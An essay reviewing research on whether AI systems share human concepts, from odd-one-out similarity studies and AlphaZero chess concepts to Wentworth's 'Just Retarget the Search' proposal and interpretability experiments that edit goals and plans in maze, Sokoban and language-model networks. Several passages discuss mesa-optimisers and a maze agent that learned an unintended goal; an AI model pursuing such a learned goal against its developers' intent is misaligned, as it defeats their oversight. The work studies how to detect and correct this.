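Much of the evidence comes from a task that both people and models can do. A participant sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object changes what counts as similar. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people may pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food. They may not if the third object is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks, which is a more specific similarity.

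The THINGS database contains 4.7 million of these judgements, which 12,340 people made about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). That many objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. Researchers predict the rest with a model that gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, for properties such as how round or how food-related it is. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that someone picks k as the odd one out of i, j and k is

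exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose the only properties are "food" and "drink", and the lists are (1, 0) for tomato, (1, 1) for milk, (1, 2) for wine and (0, 0) for table. The model then predicts that 58 per cent of people will pick the table as the odd one out from table, tomato and milk, and that 79 per cent will pick the tomato from tomato, milk and wine. Researchers fit the model by adjusting the lists so that its predictions match people's recorded choices, with a penalty that keeps most entries near zero.

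Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models about an equally large set of objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which reads only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. The lists fitted to these judgements had 66 properties, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people. The lists also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that accept images made choices closer to people's. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations have fundamental similarities to human ones but are not identical.

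The fitting method favours properties that people can interpret, so finding such properties is weaker evidence than it looks, although random choices would not have produced them. Random triplets also mostly test broad distinctions. If 100 of the 1,854 objects are animals, only about one triplet in 6,500 contains three animals, so a sample of 4.7 million would include roughly 700 comparisons purely among animals. These would give very little information about how a model tells one animal from another.

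Results can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of eliciting concepts: lists of features, choices among three items and ratings of pairs. People's concepts had much the same structure across all three tasks. The structure of GPT-3's choices among three items explained 80 per cent of the variance in people's, but its structure on one task explained less than half of the variance in its structure on another. GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer models may be more consistent, but matching people on a single task does not establish that they are.

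No model can predict every human choice, because people disagree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the amount of disagreement to estimate a ceiling of about 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Representations from language models predicted people's choices, but with accuracy below this ceiling. "The human concept" is therefore an average over people who differ, even for photographs of everyday objects.

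Two systems can also choose the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied this by treating VGG-16, an older image classifier, as a participant. They gave it 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and recorded activations near the end of the network. For each of 20 million triplets, they took the two photographs whose activations had the largest inner product as the most similar pair, and the third as the network's odd one out. They then fitted property lists to the network's choices and to people's, which gave 70 properties for the network and 68 for people.

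Two raters judged whether each property concerned meaning, such as being food or technology, or appearance, such as being round, green or stringy. Most of the human properties concerned meaning, while far more of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other image networks showed the same bias. Given a lime, a pea and a hammer, a person and a network may both pick the hammer as the odd one out, the person because it is not food and the network because it is not round and green. Given a lime, a green marble and a banana, the person picks the marble, but the network may pick the banana. When Mahner and colleagues compared the properties directly, even the network properties that had looked human-like only approximated the human ones.

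A network may contain the information that people use but give it less weight than people do. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) describes a way to correct this by learning a map x′ = Wx + b, which turns the network's representation x into one whose similarities fit human judgements. A linear map can strengthen "food" and weaken "green", but it cannot recover a distinction that the network has discarded. If the map works on new objects, the network probably already had the relevant concepts in a form that a person could find. But because the map is fitted to human judgements, its success does not show that the network would have based its own decisions on those concepts.

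### Good birds and bad birds

The odd-one-out results are mainly about broad categories, but people also make distinctions within a category. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists call this typicality, and they collected ratings of it in the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three of the classic datasets, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these with more than 40 language models of 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

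The researchers sorted each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how well the clusters matched those categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the fixed word vectors at the input and about 0.55 at each model's best layer.

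More capable models did not generally do better. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with, also came close to modern models. So language models share many of people's broad categories, but simple statistics about which words appear together are enough to recover them. The shared-data explanation predicts this result, which gives little support to the idea that models reach human categories by understanding the world better.

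Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. BERT's fixed vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.38, but most text-generating models stayed below 0.15. Correlations were even lower in the layers that separated categories best.

These low correlations show only that the angle between two word vectors doesn't measure typicality. A model might still correctly answer whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird, which would require some representation of typicality. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the comparison requires access to their internal vectors. Still, using distance to "bird" to rank how good an example something is would produce rankings that people don't share. For a goal, the ranking within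 a category can matter more than the boundary, because a system that searches for the highest-scoring option will often end up with unusual cases.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of clusters C of the items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · D

where I(X; C) is the number of bits needed to say which cluster an item is in, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and β sets the balance. Eight items in two clusters of four cost one bit, while clusters of seven and one cost about 0.54 bits. Lower scores mean more efficient clusters, and the clusters derived from models always scored lower than people's categories.

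This comparison favours the models. The distances in D are between a model's own vectors, and the clustering method, k-means, works by making those distances small. With the same number of clusters, human categories could hardly have a lower D and would have to compensate by being more uneven in size. The result therefore shows only that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's space. It does not establish that people and models use concepts for different purposes, as Shani and colleagues conclude when they suggest that human categories serve flexible reasoning instead of compression.

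### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Nearly all the models above learned from human text or human-labeled photographs. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from its activations. The concepts became readable around the time in training when the program's knowledge of openings grew quickly. A method that split the activations into parts without human labels also found several parts that people could interpret.

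The human chess concepts that probes found in AlphaZero are some of the best evidence against the view that machines have human concepts only because they learn from human data. AlphaZero never saw a human game, and nobody rewarded it for playing like a person. But chess is a small domain with fixed rules that people invented, and a probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that such probes would miss.

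They began with positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one continuation to another. The program explores possible continuations with a search procedure and estimates how good each one is. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the line it chose, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a line it rejected. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, that satisfies

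v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

plus some condition that rules out v = 0, which would satisfy this trivially. If the chosen line has activations (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and the rejected line has (1, 1) and then (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) passes and (0, 1) fails. The vector then stands for something that the chosen plan increases. For something that the plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. Keeping v small in this sense sets most of its coordinates to zero, in line with their definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

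Most vectors of this kind would be useless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers applied two filters. To test for novelty, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, AlphaZero's positions produced activations that spanned more independent directions, although the positions themselves spanned fewer as raw inputs. They kept vectors that contained information found only in AlphaZero's games. To test for teachability, they showed examples of a concept to another AI agent that lacked it, and kept the concept if the agent then improved faster on positions of that type.

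Each surviving concept became a set of puzzles. In one, White has strong pieces near the black king, and most players would capture with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black a chance to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say they cannot name such concepts without oversimplifying them. The concept in this puzzle is roughly a manoeuvre across the whole board.

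Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried more puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues describe the test as preliminary and small. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved about 6 per cent of the time. A comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles would show how much of the gain came from AlphaZero's concepts.

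If the result holds up, it is evidence against the strongest form of convergence. Chess players had studied the game for centuries without finding every concept that a program learned by playing itself, so strong learners in the same world do not automatically end up with the same concepts. But the players could learn the missing concepts from a few examples. Wentworth expects this to be common. He points out that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a thing as soon as they saw some. He expects that people could use an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until AI systems have concepts too large to fit in a human brain.

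The chess study tests that expectation only under favourable conditions. The researchers had already discarded concepts that another AI agent could not learn, and their students were among the best players in history. The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual human principles, so the players may have needed to learn only when to apply what they knew. They could also have found the same moves as AlphaZero without having the same concept. A player who misunderstands a chess concept can find out by losing a game, but people might have no similar way to find out that they had misunderstood a concept in an AI system's goal.

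Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can put some of its concepts into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for finding these concepts, called the Jacobian lens. It measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (blog post, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Together these concepts make up the "J-space", which occupies a band of intermediate layers, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.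 Having a word for each concept helps someone choosing a goal, but the method will miss concepts that people have no words for. The model may also use a word differently from its user, for example by applying "fair" to cases that the user would not call fair.

### The things people value and human values

An alignment target would have to express concepts very different from beetles, furniture and chess plans. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values as a whole are one. He once put the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about at about 70 per cent, and later raised it to at least 85 per cent.

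People disagree about why liberty matters and how much safety they would give up for it, but they could hardly have that argument without sharing roughly the same concept. A network that predicts what people say and do would benefit from the concept too. But the weight given to liberty varies between people, and even more between cultures. Wentworth says that arguments from cultural differences are the main reason he doubts that human values are a natural abstraction.

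The conditions for a natural latent help explain this doubt. Nobody could work out a Norwegian farmer's values from a Japanese banker's, so no particular set of values is redundant across people. But two random samples of a million people would give nearly the same picture of humanity's values, just as two random sets of a thousand dogs give the same picture of dogs. A network might well have that picture as a natural concept. It would describe what people value, including all their disagreements, but wouldn't settle what a system should do about those disagreements.

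One could also treat values as a property of humans, as a branching pattern is a property of trees. Any learner with a good concept of humans would then have a concept of their values. But values, unlike branches, aren't visible, and they are hard to infer from behaviour, which also reflects mistakes, habits and lack of options. People infer them partly by imagining themselves in someone else's place, and a network may have no equivalent ability.

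Wentworth guesses that a user's intention is easier to express in a network's concepts than human values are, and there are good reasons to think so. An intention belongs to one person at one time, and it leaves traces in the user's request, their corrections and whether they are satisfied. A model that predicts conversations can therefore infer it from several places, which makes the intention roughly redundant. However, the same traces fit the neighbouring concept of what the user will approve of just as well.

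None of the comparisons with people described so far tested moral concepts. Researchers could adapt the odd-one-out task by replacing the photographs with short descriptions of actions, such as breaking a promise to a friend, breaking a promise to a kidnapper and keeping a promise to a friend. The first description shares words with each of the others, so a model that relies on wording would pair it with one of them. Most people who go by whether the action was wrong would choose the first as the odd one out, even though the other two have little wording in common. The participants would have to come from several cultures so that the researchers could measure how much people agree with each other. The researchers would also need to steer the model or swap its variables, because a model might sort the descriptions as people do but ignore the distinction when it acts.

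### Love, humour and changing one's mind

A reader of the 2025 update to *The Plan* objected that love and humour may depend on how human minds are built. The reader treated such concepts, probably including "consciousness", as exceptions, without denying that natural abstractions exist. People have the relevant reactions themselves, but an AI system without those reactions might have no reason to group the same things together.

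A milder version of this objection has some experimental support. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and language models' representations of about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on features that involve them. So a learner's body and senses can affect parts of its concepts even when it has read an enormous amount of human writing. But the finding concerns what models fail to learn from text, so it is not evidence that a different kind of mind could never learn the concepts. Training on images, sound or movement might fill some of the gap.

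One reply is that a system can predict what people laugh at without finding jokes funny. Comedy, marriage and grief shape much of human behaviour, so a system that models people has to represent whatever explains that behaviour. Wentworth has also argued that enough data should outweigh differences in learners' initial beliefs. For example, two people who start with very different beliefs about a coin's bias will nearly agree after a thousand flips. Both arguments apply to a system that needs to predict people in detail. A system that learned mainly from physics simulations would have seen little data about people, and it might have no concept of humour at all.

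A concept that a system builds to predict people may also be less compact than their own. Someone with a sense of humour can judge a new joke by their own reaction, while an outsider may need a long list of regularities about timing, surprise and social status. The two could agree on every joke told so far but disagree on a new kind of joke. Similarly, in the experiments with objects, models matched people's broad categories better than their finer judgements.

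Another reader replied that getting a system to have a concept and locating that concept inside it are separate problems, and that a good outcome requires solving both. A system that shared the human mind's design would be more likely to have human concepts of value, but researchers would be no better at locating them. People already share a design, and nobody can find a particular person's concept of love among their neurons. This reply shows that copying the design of the human mind would not be enough, but it doesn't answer the objection about love and humour.

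The objection also applies to the way people's values change on reflection. Even if someone wrote today's concepts of love and fairness perfectly into an AI system's goal, the system might extend them to new situations in ways that no person would accept on reflection. The first reader suggested specifying values indirectly, by pointing the system at coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But the reader doubted that a system would form this concept unless someone taught it, and could not see how to point a search process at it.

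Teaching the concept may be the easier part, since people have written about it and a language model can learn the phrase as it learns any other. But a system can represent a question without being able to answer it, just as a person can understand "the trillionth digit of π" without knowing the digit. That digit has one correct value, whereas people's conclusions on reflection may depend on which arguments they hear first and whom they discuss them with. If so, the phrase covers a range of possible outcomes, and the system would have to choose among them. Using the user's current intention as the target avoids most of this problem because that intention already exists, but it leaves the user to work out what is worth wanting.

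## Retargeting the search: the proposal and its trials in networks

If researchers find a concept inside a network that matches what its users intend, they still have to make the network pursue it. Wentworth proposed a method for this, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022).

### Two assumptions and three steps

The proposal assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, and that the network learns a concept of a suitable target. The candidates in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* include human values, corrigibility, the user's intention and human mimicry. The proposal also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process, which can work towards many goals. Wentworth took this assumption from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who argued that training may produce a "mesa-optimiser",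 a network that pursues a goal of its own by searching internally for ways to achieve it.

Given these assumptions, the method has three steps.

1. Find the network's internal concept for the alignment target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Make that concept the goal of the search, by rewiring the search or by setting the state it starts from.

Wentworth thought the first step would probably be more like writing a sentence in the network's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He also thought researchers might have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search was only partly formed. Otherwise the network could become capable of acting on a bad goal before anyone replaced that goal.

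If retargeting worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, in which a trained network may have a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. It would leave the outer alignment problem of choosing a target that would have good results if a capable system pursued it. Wentworth valued the idea mainly for separating these two problems. He thought more complicated schemes tended to move the hard part from one component to another without removing it.

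He did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He wanted a target that fails gracefully, such as corrigibility. A system with a roughly correct concept of corrigibility might still let people correct the remaining errors.

Wentworth also argued that if either assumption failed, rival schemes would have problems too, and that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second claim is a guess and risky to rely on, because a system with many specialised skills and no central search could still do a lot of harm.

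Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that some rival schemes lose less of their effectiveness when interpretability tools are poor. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if the tools could only show which neurons are active, one debater could point out that the other was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because it requires the exact location of both the concept and the search.

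### Where the goal sits in a planner

A general-purpose search process takes a problem and returns a plan. For example, someone who can read a map can plan any journey on it, not just a memorised route to work. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth argued that trained systems might develop such a process, partly because it can solve a large problem by calling itself on smaller ones.

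Suppose a planner in Leeds has to be in Naples by Friday. It finds a flight from Manchester, so it now has to be at Manchester Airport by noon on Thursday. It calls the same search process on that problem and finds a train, for which it then has to buy a ticket. Being in Naples is the goal of the outermost call, and the other goals only serve it. To retarget this planner, a researcher would replace Naples with Lisbon in the outermost call and let the inner calls set their own goals. If the researcher replaced every goal with Lisbon, the planner could no longer work out how to get to the airport.

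A system that keeps giving its search new problems must have some part that chooses them, and Shah asked whether Wentworth was proposing to replace that part with a fixed concept. If that did no harm to the system's abilities, why wouldn't training already have put in a fixed concept of reward? Wentworth replied by introducing the outermost call, and said that only its goal should be fixed. Shah agreed that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, although he expected further problems in the details, such as where the concepts would be stored. He still thought networks would more likely depend on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

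Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult human's search. Shah doubted it, even with full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people take on arbitrary goals all the time. His example was a man whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He added that most people rarely use this ability and act mostly from habit, so a person with one hardwired goal would behave quite unlike a normal human.

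The example is good evidence that people can plan for many goals, but weaker evidence that a goal is stored in one place where someone could overwrite it. The man took on each task by understanding a request and deciding to help, which may have involved most of his mind.

The second step of the method also requires researchers to recognise a search process when they find one. *Searching for Search* argues that nobody has a clear idea of what "search" covers, because search algorithms can be far more varied than the usual examples suggest. A researcher who looks only for textbook algorithms could therefore miss a network's planning process.

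### Do efficient planners depend on their goals?

Shah doubted that the important systems would contain retargetable search. He thought it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. He also thought that search was inefficient compared with heuristics, the rules of thumb that lead quickly to a good option. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but then most of its skill would lie in thinking of those plans. If researchers changed only how the network makes the final choice, it would still be choosing among plans devised for the old goal.

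A* search, a standard path-finding method, shows how this could go wrong. At each stage it explores the place n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the cost of getting from n to the goal.

A planner starts on square 10 of a corridor with squares numbered from 0 to 20. If the goal is square 20, a good heuristic is h(n) = 20 − n. If the goal then changes to square 0 but the heuristic stays the same, every square to the right of the planner has f = 10, where f is the number of steps from the start plus h. The first square to the left has f = 1 + 11 = 12. The planner therefore explores the entire right half of the corridor before it explores the left, and examines all 21 squares. With a heuristic for the new goal, it would examine 11. In a maze with many branches, the wrong heuristic can waste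 far more effort.

Shah concluded that retargeting would mean changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that nobody would know how to write the new heuristic, even with a perfect description of the new goal. Wentworth replied that a planner can generate heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints and solving the easier version. Without walls, the shortest way through a maze is a straight line, so the straight-line distance from a square to the goal is a useful estimate that the planner can calculate for any goal. In the corridor, the heuristic becomes the distance between n and the goal square.

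Such a heuristic depends on the environment but takes the goal as an input. Wentworth expected trained systems to have general methods for producing heuristics, along with some fixed heuristics that suit their environment whatever the goal. He suggested that the fixed heuristics might include natural abstractions and subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose.

Shah then asked why a network with a single permanent goal would keep its heuristics general, since training could make it faster by building in shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth said he was imagining a different kind of system, which uses its search process for many problems.

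Another commenter objected with the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If someone retargeted it to maximise its number of pawns, the search would still run, but its heuristics for finding winning moves would no longer apply, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a new learning process. By the same argument, a network with a concept of human values might still be bad at estimating how its actions would affect those values in the long run.

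The commenter expected specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed, and compared quicksort, an efficient way of sorting a list, with random shuffling. On average, quicksort sorts 20 items in about 70 comparisons, while shuffling them at random until they are in order takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ attempts.

One reply was that the most dangerous systems will be those that generalise well, so whatever they use for planning must work for many goals. A retargeted system could be less efficient at its new goal and still do well enough, especially if researchers had retargeted all the other powerful systems too. The first commenter thought even moderate competition would make the lost efficiency matter.

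The maze and the chess engine support different conclusions because the goal changes more for the chess engine. A maze planner with a new destination still has to get from one square to another, but a chess engine given a goal other than winning can no longer use most of what it learned about good positions. Retargeting therefore depends largely on how close the new goal is to the network's training goals. A system that has learned to carry out requests from millions of people has had to plan for many goals, so it may have kept its heuristics more general than a system trained to maximise one number.

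### What an edit can change

In experiments on real networks, researchers have edited several different things, only some of them goals. Suppose a driver is heading for York. Grabbing the wheel to force one turn changes a single action. Persuading the driver to take the coast road changes the plan, and persuading them to go to Hull instead changes the goal. One way to test whether the goal has really changed is to close a road and see whether the driver finds another way to Hull. Moving York on the driver's map would also send them to a new place, but it would do so by giving them a false belief about where York is, and their goal would stay the same.

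### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports activations that could redirect an agent in a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent's network, which has 3.5 million parameters, by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a region of 5 × 5 squares in the top right-hand corner of the maze. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the intended one, which is the problem that retargeting is supposed to solve.

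Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple classifier using three measures of distance predicted which way the agent would go 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path, which is the only distance that would affect an ideal planner's choice.

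About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activations in those channels with those from other mazes. The agent's preferred move where the routes diverged changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place, so the channels probably carry some other information too.

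They then chose a square and set the corresponding activation in channel 55, one of the network's 32,768 activations at that layer, to a high value. The agent often went to that square instead of the real cheese, but sometimes it ignored the edit, much as the unedited agent sometimes ignored the cheese.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to each step on the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 for an edit to channel 55 alone and 0.695 for weaker edits to all 11 channels. Because the score is an average per step, it differs from the rate at which the agent reaches the target. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3 per cent of the time,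 although it could still arrive after a detour.

The edits raised the probability of reaching squares all over the maze, but the agent was harder to direct to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must track cheese in other ways that the researchers had not found. Someone who wanted to replace the goal completely would have to find those too.

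Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as retargetable, but the edit may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, rather than its goal. The network behaved as if the cheese were somewhere else, and the agent went on seeking cheese. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They calculated how the activations changed when cheese was present and subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more.

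They had more success with a vector for the top right-hand corner, calculated from a maze altered to extend further towards it. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and it worked in combination with subtracting the cheese vector. This is closer to changing the balance between two goals, but subtracting the corner vector did not make the agent avoid the corner. The network had already learned both goals in training, and the experiments did not give it a new one, such as finding a different object. It also pursued the chosen squares unreliably away from familiar routes.

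### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays the game very well, although nobody gave it a model of the rules or a planning algorithm. It solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

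In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for these plans inside a network of this type. They trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For each square, a probe read only the 32 activations at the corresponding position in one layer. The predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

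The paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a path led nowhere, the network often replaced it with another. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the plans the probes decoded became more accurate. This is good evidence that training can produce something like search, at least in a small world where planning helps.

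To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the agent could choose its own route and 200 where it could choose where to push a box. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

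| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of these vectors evidently also steered the agent away from the short route. The probes' vectors did so much more reliably.

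These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal, which was still to get every box onto a target. The agent carried out the new plan competently. The researchers specified only the first direction of the long route and ruled out the short one, and the agent worked out the rest. However, they had designed the levels to have a convenient alternative, and they repeated the "never" edit at every step.

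In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that probes are not necessary. They studied another network of the same design, which plays on 10 × 10 boards, and labelled its 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, the "path channels", a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

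They also edited channels at 10,000 moments from ordinary games to make the agent take a different move from the one it had chosen. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2 per cent for channels and 20.7 per cent for probes, partly because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The scores measure changes to single actions, not whether the agent then pursued anything new.

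The study's account of how the network builds its plans is more relevant to the dispute over heuristics. Some of its weights extend a path by one square in the direction of travel, and others let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. The same weights do this wherever the targets are, so the network has learned rules about the environment that take the target's position as an input. That is roughly what Wentworth expected. But the rules cover only one kind of goal, pushing a box to a square. They would help little if someone wanted the boxes arranged in a line or kept away from the agent.

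Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. The edit allowed longer plans to remain stable without changing their goal. This shows that the planning process can work outside training conditions, but the result covers only one level and required adjusting the network.

They argue that their network is an agentic mesa-optimiser because it has an internal planning process and a learned way of valuing moves that differs from the reward. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, but the values in the path channels do not depend on a plan's length. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect to the target sooner. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

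The network satisfies the definition fairly well, but it lacks the separate goal that retargeting requires. The goal "put the boxes on the targets" seems to be spread across the weights that recognise targets and start paths there, rather than held in a single variable. A closer trial of Wentworth's idea would write a false target into the channels that represent target positions, then test whether the agent can deliver a box there in levels with new obstacles. That would still change only where the network represents its targets, as with the cheese. Giving it a different kind of goal would probably require new weights.

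### Planned words in language models

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write well without planning ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to produce earlier words that lead up to the planned one (backward planning). A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it does not need that representation to produce "is" next, so this is not backward planning.

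Earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Hanna and Ameisen describe, met both conditions. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. When the researchers changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it. This is the nearest language-model equivalent of the Sokoban edits, because the edit replaced a target and the model wrote a different line to reach the new one, although the target was only the last word of a line.

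Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what one part of a network computes, so that researchers can trace how features affect each other. In the simplest task, a model completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

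Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely when a model had been right. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely when a model had been wrong. The same edits hardly affected sentences that called for "a", which the models tend to produce anyway. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned-word features act largely through later features that determine the article.

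These edits changed a single word by altering the representation of the next word. In another test, the researchers steered models with the planning features. The models often produced the planned noun, which was the new target, but seldom changed the article before it to match.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. The researchers generated 985 opening lines and asked each model for a second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Its features for the required sound were active at the end of the first line, and the model attended to them near the end of the second. When the researchers weakened those features and strengthened the features for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time.

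The rest of the line also changed, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the edited and the original lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. If it had been planning backwards from the rhyme, it should have succeeded more often with the edited lines. The edit therefore changed the model's target, but there was little sign that the model planned the rest of the line to reach it.

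A few features in the larger models did seem to support short plans. Each promoted a particular word before the model reached it, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers steered simple children's stories with these features, the word often appeared, and larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it. But few outputs were coherent while also containing the word and adapting the context to it, and the results depended heavily on the steering strength.

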